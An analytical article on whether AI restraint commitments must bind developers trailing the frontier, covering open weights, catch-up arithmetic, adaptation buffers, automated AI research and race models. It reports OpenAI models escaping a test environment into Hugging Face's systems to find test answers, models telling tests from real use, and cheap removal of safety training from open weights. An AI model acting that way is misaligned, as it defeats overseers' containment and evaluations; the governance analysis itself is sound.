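# Whether AI restraint commitments must bind developers trailing the frontier

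## What a restraint commitment is and whom it could bind

A restraint commitment is a promise by an AI developer to slow or stop development, to withhold a model from release, or to develop only with set safeguards. Companies make such promises in their own safety policies, and since 2023 researchers and executives have proposed broader ones. The proposals mainly concern the few companies that build the most capable models. Other developers follow some months behind, and many publish their models for anyone to download. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether promises made only by the leading companies can hold back AI development or release for long.

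Suppose the leading companies agree to stop at their models' current level of ability, but a developer four months behind them does not agree and continues training. If it keeps its pace, it reaches that level in four months and puts its model on the internet, and its next model exceeds it. The leading companies must then give up the agreement, keep it while the newcomer overtakes them, or bring the newcomer in. They have still gained four months, and possibly more, since a developer that was learning from the leaders' newest models would have fewer new ones to learn from. The value of those months depends on which danger the companies were worried about and what anyone does with the time.

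### Leaders, followers and open weights

The frontier means the most capable AI models existing at a given time. The public frontier includes only released models, so the two can differ when a laboratory has a stronger model it has not released. A leader is a developer whose models are at the frontier. At the end of 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. A follower is a developer whose best model matches what the leaders had some months earlier, and the lag is how long after a leader the follower reaches a given level of capability. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model lagged by about three months on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,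 2026).

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and lets customers use the model only through its own services. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free for every purpose. They count a model as closed even if customers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) through the company's service.

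Open-weight is also a weaker claim than open source. An open-source developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can rebuild the model and study how it was made. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between the two because the company releases much but not all of its training data. The weights are what matter for restraint, because they are enough to run a model and change it. Licence terms add little restraint. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

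Nobody can take back published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also can't repair those copies. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected file, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and anyone who wants to keep the flaw will not install it.

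Built-in safeguards are fragile for the same reason. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals out at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose. Researchers are looking for protections that still work after the weights are published. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this is ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful knowledge. OpenAI used some methods of this kind for its open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, and reported that even hostile retraining did not bring them up to its high-risk thresholds.

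### What developers can hold back

The most sweeping kind of restraint applies to training itself. An early proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but not to pause AI development in general. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

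So although the letter was worded to cover every developer, it would have halted only the few laboratories able to train systems beyond GPT-4. A developer well behind OpenAI could have kept advancing until it reached that level. A ceiling of this sort lets followers catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, provided that it still applies when the followers reach it. Otherwise it binds only the companies that got there first.

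The letter had a mixed reception. Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", while an Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the debate without endorsing a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, says that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. One complaint was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

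Slowing down is a milder form of the same restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He disclosed a training delay in November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A follower that carries on can undo the whole effect of a stop or slowdown on which AI systems exist, but not whatever the leaders or anyone else learned about safety in the meantime.

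Restraint on release lets a developer train a model but requires it to keep the model in-house or give it only to selected customers. In mid-2026 the US government imposed this sort of restraint on two leading developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government ordered these restrictions, but a voluntary commitment could take the same form.

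A follower can undo such restraint without anyone's permission by releasing a model that can do the same things. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, what another considers too dangerous to open. The follower may sell access to the capability through a closed model or make it permanently available by releasing the weights. A thief who posted a leader's withheld weights would also make the capability permanently available, even if there were no follower. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

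Under restraint on safeguards, a developer trains and releases models as it likes but agrees to test for dangerous abilities, filter what the models will answer, monitor customers and protect the weights. Many companies write these conditions as if-then commitments, in which a stated measure takes effect once a model crosses a stated threshold. Twelve companies published or updated documents of this kind in 2025. A single proposal can mix safeguards with limits on pace. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. Three concern risk assessment, audits and resident outside evaluators, one is a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the design of their successors, and one is pacing as such.

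A follower can undo only part of the benefit of a leader's testing and safeguards. Customers turned away by the leader's filter can go to a model without one, so the filter protects the public only as long as every comparable model has one. But the leader's own systems remain better tested and better guarded whatever other developers do.

### Who the followers are

A closed commercial rival sells access to a model somewhat weaker than the leaders'. It may have few or no safeguards and be unwilling to sign any commitment, but it keeps control of the model. It can still add filters, cut off customers or withdraw the model if a law or later agreement requires it. An agreement that initially leaves out such a rival can therefore be extended to cover it later.

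There is no such second chance with models that open-weight companies have already published. Most of the prominent open-weight companies are now Chinese, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Raschka ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American one. NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI have also published weights, and OpenAI's example shows that a frontier leader can release its weaker models this way. An agreement among American companies would therefore cover some open-weight developers but miss Moonshot, the one closest to the frontier.

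Some academic and small laboratories, such as Ai2, EleutherAI and the Marin project, publish data and code along with their weights so that other researchers can reproduce the work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which groups like these cannot afford. They may matter more as users of larger companies' weights, which they study, adapt and sometimes republish.

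A universal commitment, as used here, binds every developer able to reach the restricted capability, which need not include every university. The number of developers it must bind grows as training methods and chips improve each year and make the capability cheaper to reach. Astral Codex Ten considers an extreme case in which people could one day train on a laptop what now takes a data centre. No list of signatories could then include everyone able to reach the capability. A leaders-only commitment binds the leading developers and leaves followers free, however close behind they are.

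### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong.

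Loss of control can begin before any release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems, where they searched for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so it fell well short of loss of control as defined above. But OpenAI had never intended to release the research system, Nolan reports, so a promise to withhold it would not have prevented the intrusion. Commitments on training and on precautions inside the laboratory matter most for this kind of harm. A follower can cause such harm once it trains a system of similar ability, perhaps with less care, and if it publishes the weights, many people will run that system where the follower cannot monitor it.

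The risk of misuse depends largely on how many people hold a capability and how well everyone else has prepared. The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when defenders can prepare by, for example, repairing software that a new model has shown to be vulnerable or getting companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. A follower's open-weight release ends the buffer for whatever that model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe the marginal risk of a release as the amount by which it raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A follower that publishes a capability adds comparatively little risk if the leaders already sell it freely, but if they have held it back, the follower may be the first to make it available to the public.

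### The two positions

On one view, it makes sense to bind only the leading developers, because new dangers appear first in their models and they can use their lead to work on safety without waiting for the rest of the world. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a country two years ahead of its rival, which could pause for almost two years just before building dangerous AI and still get there first. In theory, a single leading laboratory could do the same alone. Exempting trailing developers is also a matter of fairness and competition, and Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of small companies away from the frontier. This view also does not require a treaty with China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want American companies to slow down together even if no such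 deal is possible. They think the right question is how large the gap would be after a slowdown, since Chinese developers depend partly on American models and chips.

The other view is that a commitment that does not bind followers is temporary at best. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, assumes for the sake of argument that the leading laboratories have perfect safety methods, and holds that "the entire paradigm collapses" once an open model reaches the same level. Harpaz proposes halting production of the specialised chips, which would constrain everyone who needs new ones. A pause that careful companies obey and others ignore could put the less careful in front. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories have signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to slow the whole frontier at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace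 the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland still wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, before an agreement exists, to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious.

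## The case for binding only the leading labs

People who would bind only the leading labs rely on four claims. The first is that new dangers appear earliest in the most capable models. The second is that people are most likely to lose control of AI by letting it do AI research, and only the leaders have the models and computing power for that. The third is that trailing developers reach the same capabilities late enough for everyone else to prepare. The fourth is that a commitment among a few companies is cheaper and easier to check than one that covers every developer. Automated research is mainly a worry about loss of control, while time to prepare matters mostly for misuse, so one could accept part of the argument and reject the rest.

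### Why new dangers appear at the frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a formula to explain why the biggest spenders should reach each new capability first. They write an AI model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h converts that money into the number of calculations it buys at current chip prices, and f_a converts those calculations into performance using current training methods. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time.

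A fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which is called the performance effect. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach today and the price halves every year. A company with $25 million can afford it in two years. By then, a company still spending $100 million has a model that would cost $400 million today.

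As long as the leaders keep spending, they stay ahead, and other developers only reach levels the leaders have already passed. Pilz and colleagues think the real gap is wider than the formula implies. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4. Leading companies have also stopped publishing their best methods. Published or stolen weights narrow the gap, because anyone who has them doesn't need to pay for the training.

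Events since 2023 mostly fit the case for binding only the leading labs. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

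The main exception also comes from biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised tools like this could play a large part in making bioweapons. A commitment among the builders of the largest general-purpose models would not cover them. Leading labs may also fail to notice a danger in their own models until after release. Bengio and colleagues say models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could get through testing undetected.

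One objection to binding only the leading labs is that followers will reach the same level later and take less care. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect some developers to skip safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. Their example is Mistral, a French company that released some of its model weights without safeguards and left users to test and refine their own moderation. One company's policy in 2024 is weak evidence about today's followers, most of which are Chinese, but it is hard to dispute that developers' choices will vary more as their number grows. The objection also applies to loss of control. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a leader correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and shelves it, the ability to build such a model still spreads.

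Defenders of a leaders-only commitment can argue that by the time trailing developers build a dangerous model, the leaders will have a better one. The leaders could use it to find and fix software flaws before criminals with the weaker model exploit them. This argument is weaker in biology, where even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

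The argument also assumes that the leaders are still ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe what happens when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in recognising handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller developers catch up. Leaders who promise to stop at a given level of capability impose such a ceiling on themselves alone, and will gradually lose the advantage of having better models to defend against followers. Leaders can keep that advantage if they promise safeguards but continue to advance.

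### Automated AI research

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design better successors, which design better ones in turn, while people do less of the work. The fear is that a flaw in one generation's aims could pass to the next before any human researcher found it.

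A developer running such a loop would need strong models to act as the researchers and a lot of computing power for the models and their experiments. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that large spenders could assign more and better automated workers to improve chips and training methods. Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power determines the pace, according to a summary by gentic.news.

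Leading labs have begun to publish figures on their progress in automating AI research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Leading research is a much stricter measure than writing code, where Claude's share had passed 80% by June. Anthropic has also compared models with people at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, though people were still better at deciding which problems matter.

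OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that people still set its research priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI's agents were completing, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The November instalment of *Research acceleration* put the March figure at 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder jobs of writing code to run models. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% are not comparable, because OpenAI counted successes among the tasks its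 researchers chose to hand over, while Anthropic estimated a share of all its research and development.

The nearest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

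People read these numbers differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that bottlenecks may appear. Anthropic sees itself as on a path where people continue to direct the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company.

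All these figures come from leaders, and they don't show that followers can't do the same. A follower a few months behind will soon have models as good as the ones that led a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. It is more likely to lack the computing power to run them. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. The claim that only leaders can automate research therefore depends mostly on computing power and is weakest for a well-funded follower.

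It also depends on research continuing to need such resources. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, list this among the assumptions behind their proposals. If millions of people could afford to make frontier models, they write, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and protect against dangerous uses.

If commitments bind only the leading labs, a small lab could discover a cheap way to make AI more capable without breaking any promise. Some AI safety researchers expect the next big advance to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results for anyone to copy. The discovery might not require a new model. Anderljung and colleagues list techniques that make existing models more capable after release, such as telling a model to reason step by step, and anyone can apply a new technique to weights they have already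 downloaded.

Supporters of limits on computing power answer that most new methods pay off only at large scale, so a small laboratory would struggle to find or exploit them. That is a guess about future research. A published method would also help the leaders, who have more computing power, unless they have promised to stop. Still, the small laboratory is a poor argument for binding followers, because a universal commitment that identifies dangerous projects by the size of their computing clusters would miss it too. Catching it would require controls on research and publication, which would be far more intrusive.

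### Time to prepare

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) starts from the same falling costs. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies that target the frontier, wherever it happens to be, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The frontier involves a few enormous computing clusters, but a fixed capability soon spreads beyond regulators' control, because a high-end gaming chip can often do what took a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier.

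Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking over time. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that, even without such a decline, nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

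Toner would use the adaptation buffer to make a dangerous capability less dangerous once it spreads, rather than try to prevent its spread for ever. Critical infrastructure operators could rework their security with government help. Software companies could build the best models' abilities into defensive tools before attackers have anything equivalent. Governments could prepare for pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

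Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the point at which they act. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. Hiding employees' contact details is avoidance, because it makes the attack harder to attempt. Training staff to recognise the emails is defence. Planting false documents among the real ones is a remedy, because it makes what the criminal steals less useful. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup power for hospitals.

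Developers can lengthen the buffer by restraining releases, which postpones the date when a capability becomes widely available. They can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner, because Toner counts the buffer from the moment when people can clearly forecast a capability, even if no model has it yet. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology are useful because they help with this forecasting. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

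A buffer helps only if someone uses it, and the precedents are discouraging. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They blame such delays on poor communication between those who understand a risk and those who could act on it, on institutions that lack money or expertise, and on the difficulty of coordinating between countries. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what makes a society resilient.

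Some defenders do start early. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. But Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, to prevent enormous damage, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is most pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. METR's estimate of a doubled pace makes that scenario more pressing, since defenders would face new capabilities twice as often.

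Binding followers as well would lengthen the buffer. That would help slow defenders, but not a government or company with no plan to prepare.

### Fewer companies to bind

Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the early case for a narrow scope. They proposed safety standards, reporting requirements and perhaps licences for a small, resource-intensive subset of AI development. Their proposal was for law, but much of the reasoning also applies to voluntary commitments. Developers of modest models would face no new burdens. Small companies that build products on a leader's model would benefit too, because the leader would already have dealt with the most serious problems.

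A narrow scope should also make compliance easier to check. Pilz and colleagues note that a small number of cloud companies probably own a large fraction of all AI computing power, so a government could monitor the largest clusters and see who was training what. It is harder to tell how capable the resulting models are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each laboratory adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's own figures, but points out that pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stay within a loss limit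 and still improve its models through reinforcement learning.

Developers outside the agreement make it harder to verify that the leaders are complying. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A leader that publishes proof of its restraint may help unbound rivals catch up. Resident evaluators are one way to avoid this, since they can see the evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This is feasible for three companies but much harder for dozens of developers in several countries.

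Even a few parties may fail to agree. Axios reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" say competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing alone, so a leaders-only commitment has to include every leader. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, that those companies could come to dominate their regulator, and that other companies would move to countries with looser rules. To discourage such moves, they suggest regulating which models people in a country may use, wherever the developer is based. Such a rule would cover foreign followers' closed services, but it would be hard to enforce against downloadable weights.

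The burden stays small only if the threshold rises with the frontier. A commitment that binds whoever is at the frontier will always cover a handful of companies, but it lets trailing developers pass the level of capability at which the leaders first saw danger. A fixed threshold would bind these developers once they reached it, but as development costs fall it would also cover ever smaller developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless leave room for a fixed threshold, writing that once developers know a certain kind of training run produces dangerous capabilities, regulators will be able to identify similar runs even when the resulting models are no longer state of the art.

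### Which harms the argument covers

If all four claims hold, the case for binding only the leading labs is strongest for the risk of loss of control inside those labs. Lawfare suggests that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally. The leading labs can limit their own training and automated research, and take internal precautions, without waiting for anyone else.

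The protection ends when a follower reaches the dangerous level. Toner explicitly leaves loss of control out of the case for adaptation, because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but no experience with machines more capable than people. The leaders would have to learn how to control such systems during the lag, and the followers would have to adopt what the leaders learned. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to work only while few developers can reach the capability. They think a longer pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

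Bernardi and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control, in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee those decisions. A commitment by the leading labs does little about this, since a trailing lab's model may be good enough for many of them. Rules requiring human approval for the most important decisions would apply whichever model an institution used.

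A commitment that binds only the leading labs delays misuse. The delay is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the leaders' models in the meantime. In biology, the benefit depends more on whether governments have tightened controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment before a follower publishes a comparable model.

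## How long leaders' restraint lasts if followers continue

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, by Knaan Harpaz, argues that even perfect safety work at the leading labs fails once open models catch up. On this view, the leaders' safety work helps only for as long as open models lag behind. Harpaz calls that lag "a countdown" and puts it at anything from a few months to a year and a half. Even if an open model has safety training, users can cheaply remove it. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour on a single chip, for less than $2.50, and the model kept its general abilities.

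Harpaz sees no promising way to make published weights resist such retraining, but filtering the training data helps. A bigger weakness is that the argument treats all harms alike. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers a case where the leaders have learned to make their models safe but open models are dangerous. The leaders' models would have about six months to warn people and prepare, and defenders would probably keep the advantage afterwards, so the threat of an AI takeover from open models is limited. Astral Codex Ten finds misuse more troubling, but expects governments to clamp down after a first, small disaster. It concedes that AI could improve so fast that the first disaster is a large one.

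Those six months are the lead of companies that are still advancing. If the leaders stop, how fast their lead shrinks depends on the followers. Harpaz's countdown assumes that followers keep up their speed. But the six-month figure comes from measurements made while the leaders were racing and followers had a steady supply of new models to learn from. Followers would catch up in six months only if they kept moving as fast after the leaders stopped. Harpaz partly concedes this by arguing that a halt in chip production would slow open projects more than leading labs that already own large clusters.

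### A simple catch-up model

A simple model with invented inputs illustrates how much the assumption matters. One unit of capability is the improvement the leaders used to make in a month. Followers start L units behind and advance s units a month, while the leaders slow to p units a month, where p = 0 is a complete stop. The gap then shrinks by s − p units each month, so followers catch up after L / (s − p) months if s is greater than p, and never catch up otherwise.

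| Leaders' rate (p) | Followers' rate (s) | Starting gap (L) | Months until followers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | never |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4, plus an unreleased lead of 3 | 14 |

The first row shows Harpaz's countdown, in which the leaders stop and followers continue at full speed. If half of the followers' progress came from the leaders' newest models, their rate would fall to 0.5 and the pause would last eight months. At a quarter of their old speed, it would last 16 months.

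When followers are slow, an unreleased lead takes them longer to close than it took the leaders to build. Followers would match the best public model after eight months. At half speed, they would need another six months to cover three months of unreleased progress, for a total of 14. The 14-month figure matters for loss of control inside a laboratory, and the eight-month figure matters for misuse.

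When the leaders slow down without stopping, small differences in the followers' speed greatly change how long they take to catch up. Suppose the leaders start four months ahead, measured at their full speed, and then slow to half speed. Followers moving at 0.75 of that full speed catch up in 16 months, while followers at 0.6 take 40. Nobody can estimate the followers' speed well enough to tell these cases apart in advance, so nobody can predict how long a promise to slow down "until the others catch up" will last.

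Followers can also reach a dangerous capability before they catch up with the leaders. If followers start four months behind and continue at full speed while the leaders go at half speed, they need eight months to catch up. But they reach the leaders' starting point after four months, whether or not the leaders slow down. Slowing the leaders therefore does not delay misuse of capabilities the leaders already have, unless it also slows the followers.

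The same calculation applies if leaders promise to withhold models from release. Leaders who keep training but publish nothing have a public rate of zero and a private rate of one. Followers at full speed pass the best public model after four months, so withholding delays public access by four months. The leaders' private lead stays at four months.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that followers advance at a constant speed. But if they learn mainly by imitating the leaders' models, they will slow down as they run out of things to copy. If a four-month gap halves every four months, for example, followers will be one month behind after eight months and will never fully catch up. This would reduce the risk of loss of control, because nobody would pass the level at which the leaders stopped, but people could still misuse models just below that level.

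If the leading developers pause, how soon someone builds a system beyond today's frontier depends on how fast their followers progress. For example, if a loss-of-control danger begins 12 months of progress ahead of the leaders, they would reach it in a year by racing. If they stop, followers who start four months behind would reach it in 16 months at full speed or 32 at half speed, so the pause would delay the danger by four or 20 months. If the followers also stall, the delay lasts as long as the leaders' pause.

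Sudden jumps could shorten the pause. A follower might discover a much better training method, or a thief might publish the leaders' weights and close the whole gap at once. The pause ends when the fastest follower catches up, so the average follower's speed matters little. Even if each of a dozen developers has only a small chance of a breakthrough, a long pause gives one of them plenty of time to make one.

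Leaders may also resume before followers catch up. A company with a four-month lead that stops for three months while followers continue at full speed is still one month ahead, and it may then move faster than before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months while it holds back, so the lab has more chips when it returns to research than when it stopped.

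For the same reason, halving a lab's research effort doesn't halve its speed. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 25% takes 22 months to make progress that would otherwise have taken 18. Its average speed is about 0.8 times what it would have been, so a promise to halve research computing would be a much milder restraint than it sounds.

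### Spending a lead on safety

If followers continue at full speed, leaders with a four-month lead can delay their own progress by four months before the followers catch up. If they stop completely, the followers catch up in four months. At half speed, the lead lasts eight months, but the leaders make four months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is still four months. They can delay longer only if the followers slow down too.

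Zach Stein-Perlman observes in *Slowing AI* that leading labs that use up their lead now cannot use it later, and argues that time is usually worth more shortly before someone deploys a critically dangerous model. By then, safety researchers will have stronger models to help them and a better idea of what dangerous systems look like, and governments will probably be more attentive. Above all, the labs will have the model they need to make safe. Until that model exists, they can't spend the extra time and money needed to make it safe, which safety researchers call the alignment tax.

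An early pause by the leaders alone could use up the lead they will need later. Suppose they stop for four months at a harmless level of capability while followers continue at full speed. When someone approaches the dangerous level, several rivals will have caught up, and the leaders will have no time left to pause. The companies that cared enough to pause may also have lost their influence over how others build the dangerous system. If they had kept their four-month lead, they could have used it to examine that system.

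It is hard to recognise the right moment to pause. Stein-Perlman admits that many of the advantages of extra time late in AI development depend on people realising that it is late. A company that plans to pause later has a commercial reason to keep deciding that it is still too early. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That risk will be at least as great when the models are more valuable. Stein-Perlman was writing in 2023, before top labs reported that their models were leading a substantial part of AI research, so the case for using up some of the lead now is stronger than it was then.

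An early pause may also have political effects that the budget comparison does not count. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks AI is dangerous is more believable than one that issues warnings while it races, and its pause might persuade a government to bind other developers. Stein-Perlman thinks policies that slow AI now would mostly make similar policies more likely later, so acting early through laws need not reduce the ability to act later, as using up a lead does.

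Some ways of slowing AI shrink the leaders' lead faster than others. Stein-Perlman's example of one that shrinks it quickly is a temporary ban on training runs above a fixed threshold of 10^25 calculations, which holds back the leaders while everyone else catches up. In the catch-up model, this ban lowers p and leaves s unchanged. Making computing power more expensive slows everyone about equally. Slowing the spread of ideas between labs holds back followers more than leaders, which preserves the lead.

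### Adding competitors

The catch-up model assumes that the leaders show restraint and estimates only how long it lasts. A follower that is closing in may also make the leaders less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's level of precaution. The teams also share a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

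If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each of n teams chooses a level of precaution equal to μ/(en), capped at 1. With both μ and e set to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each extra competitor makes winning less likely.

Extra teams also raise the danger when all teams know each other's skill, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

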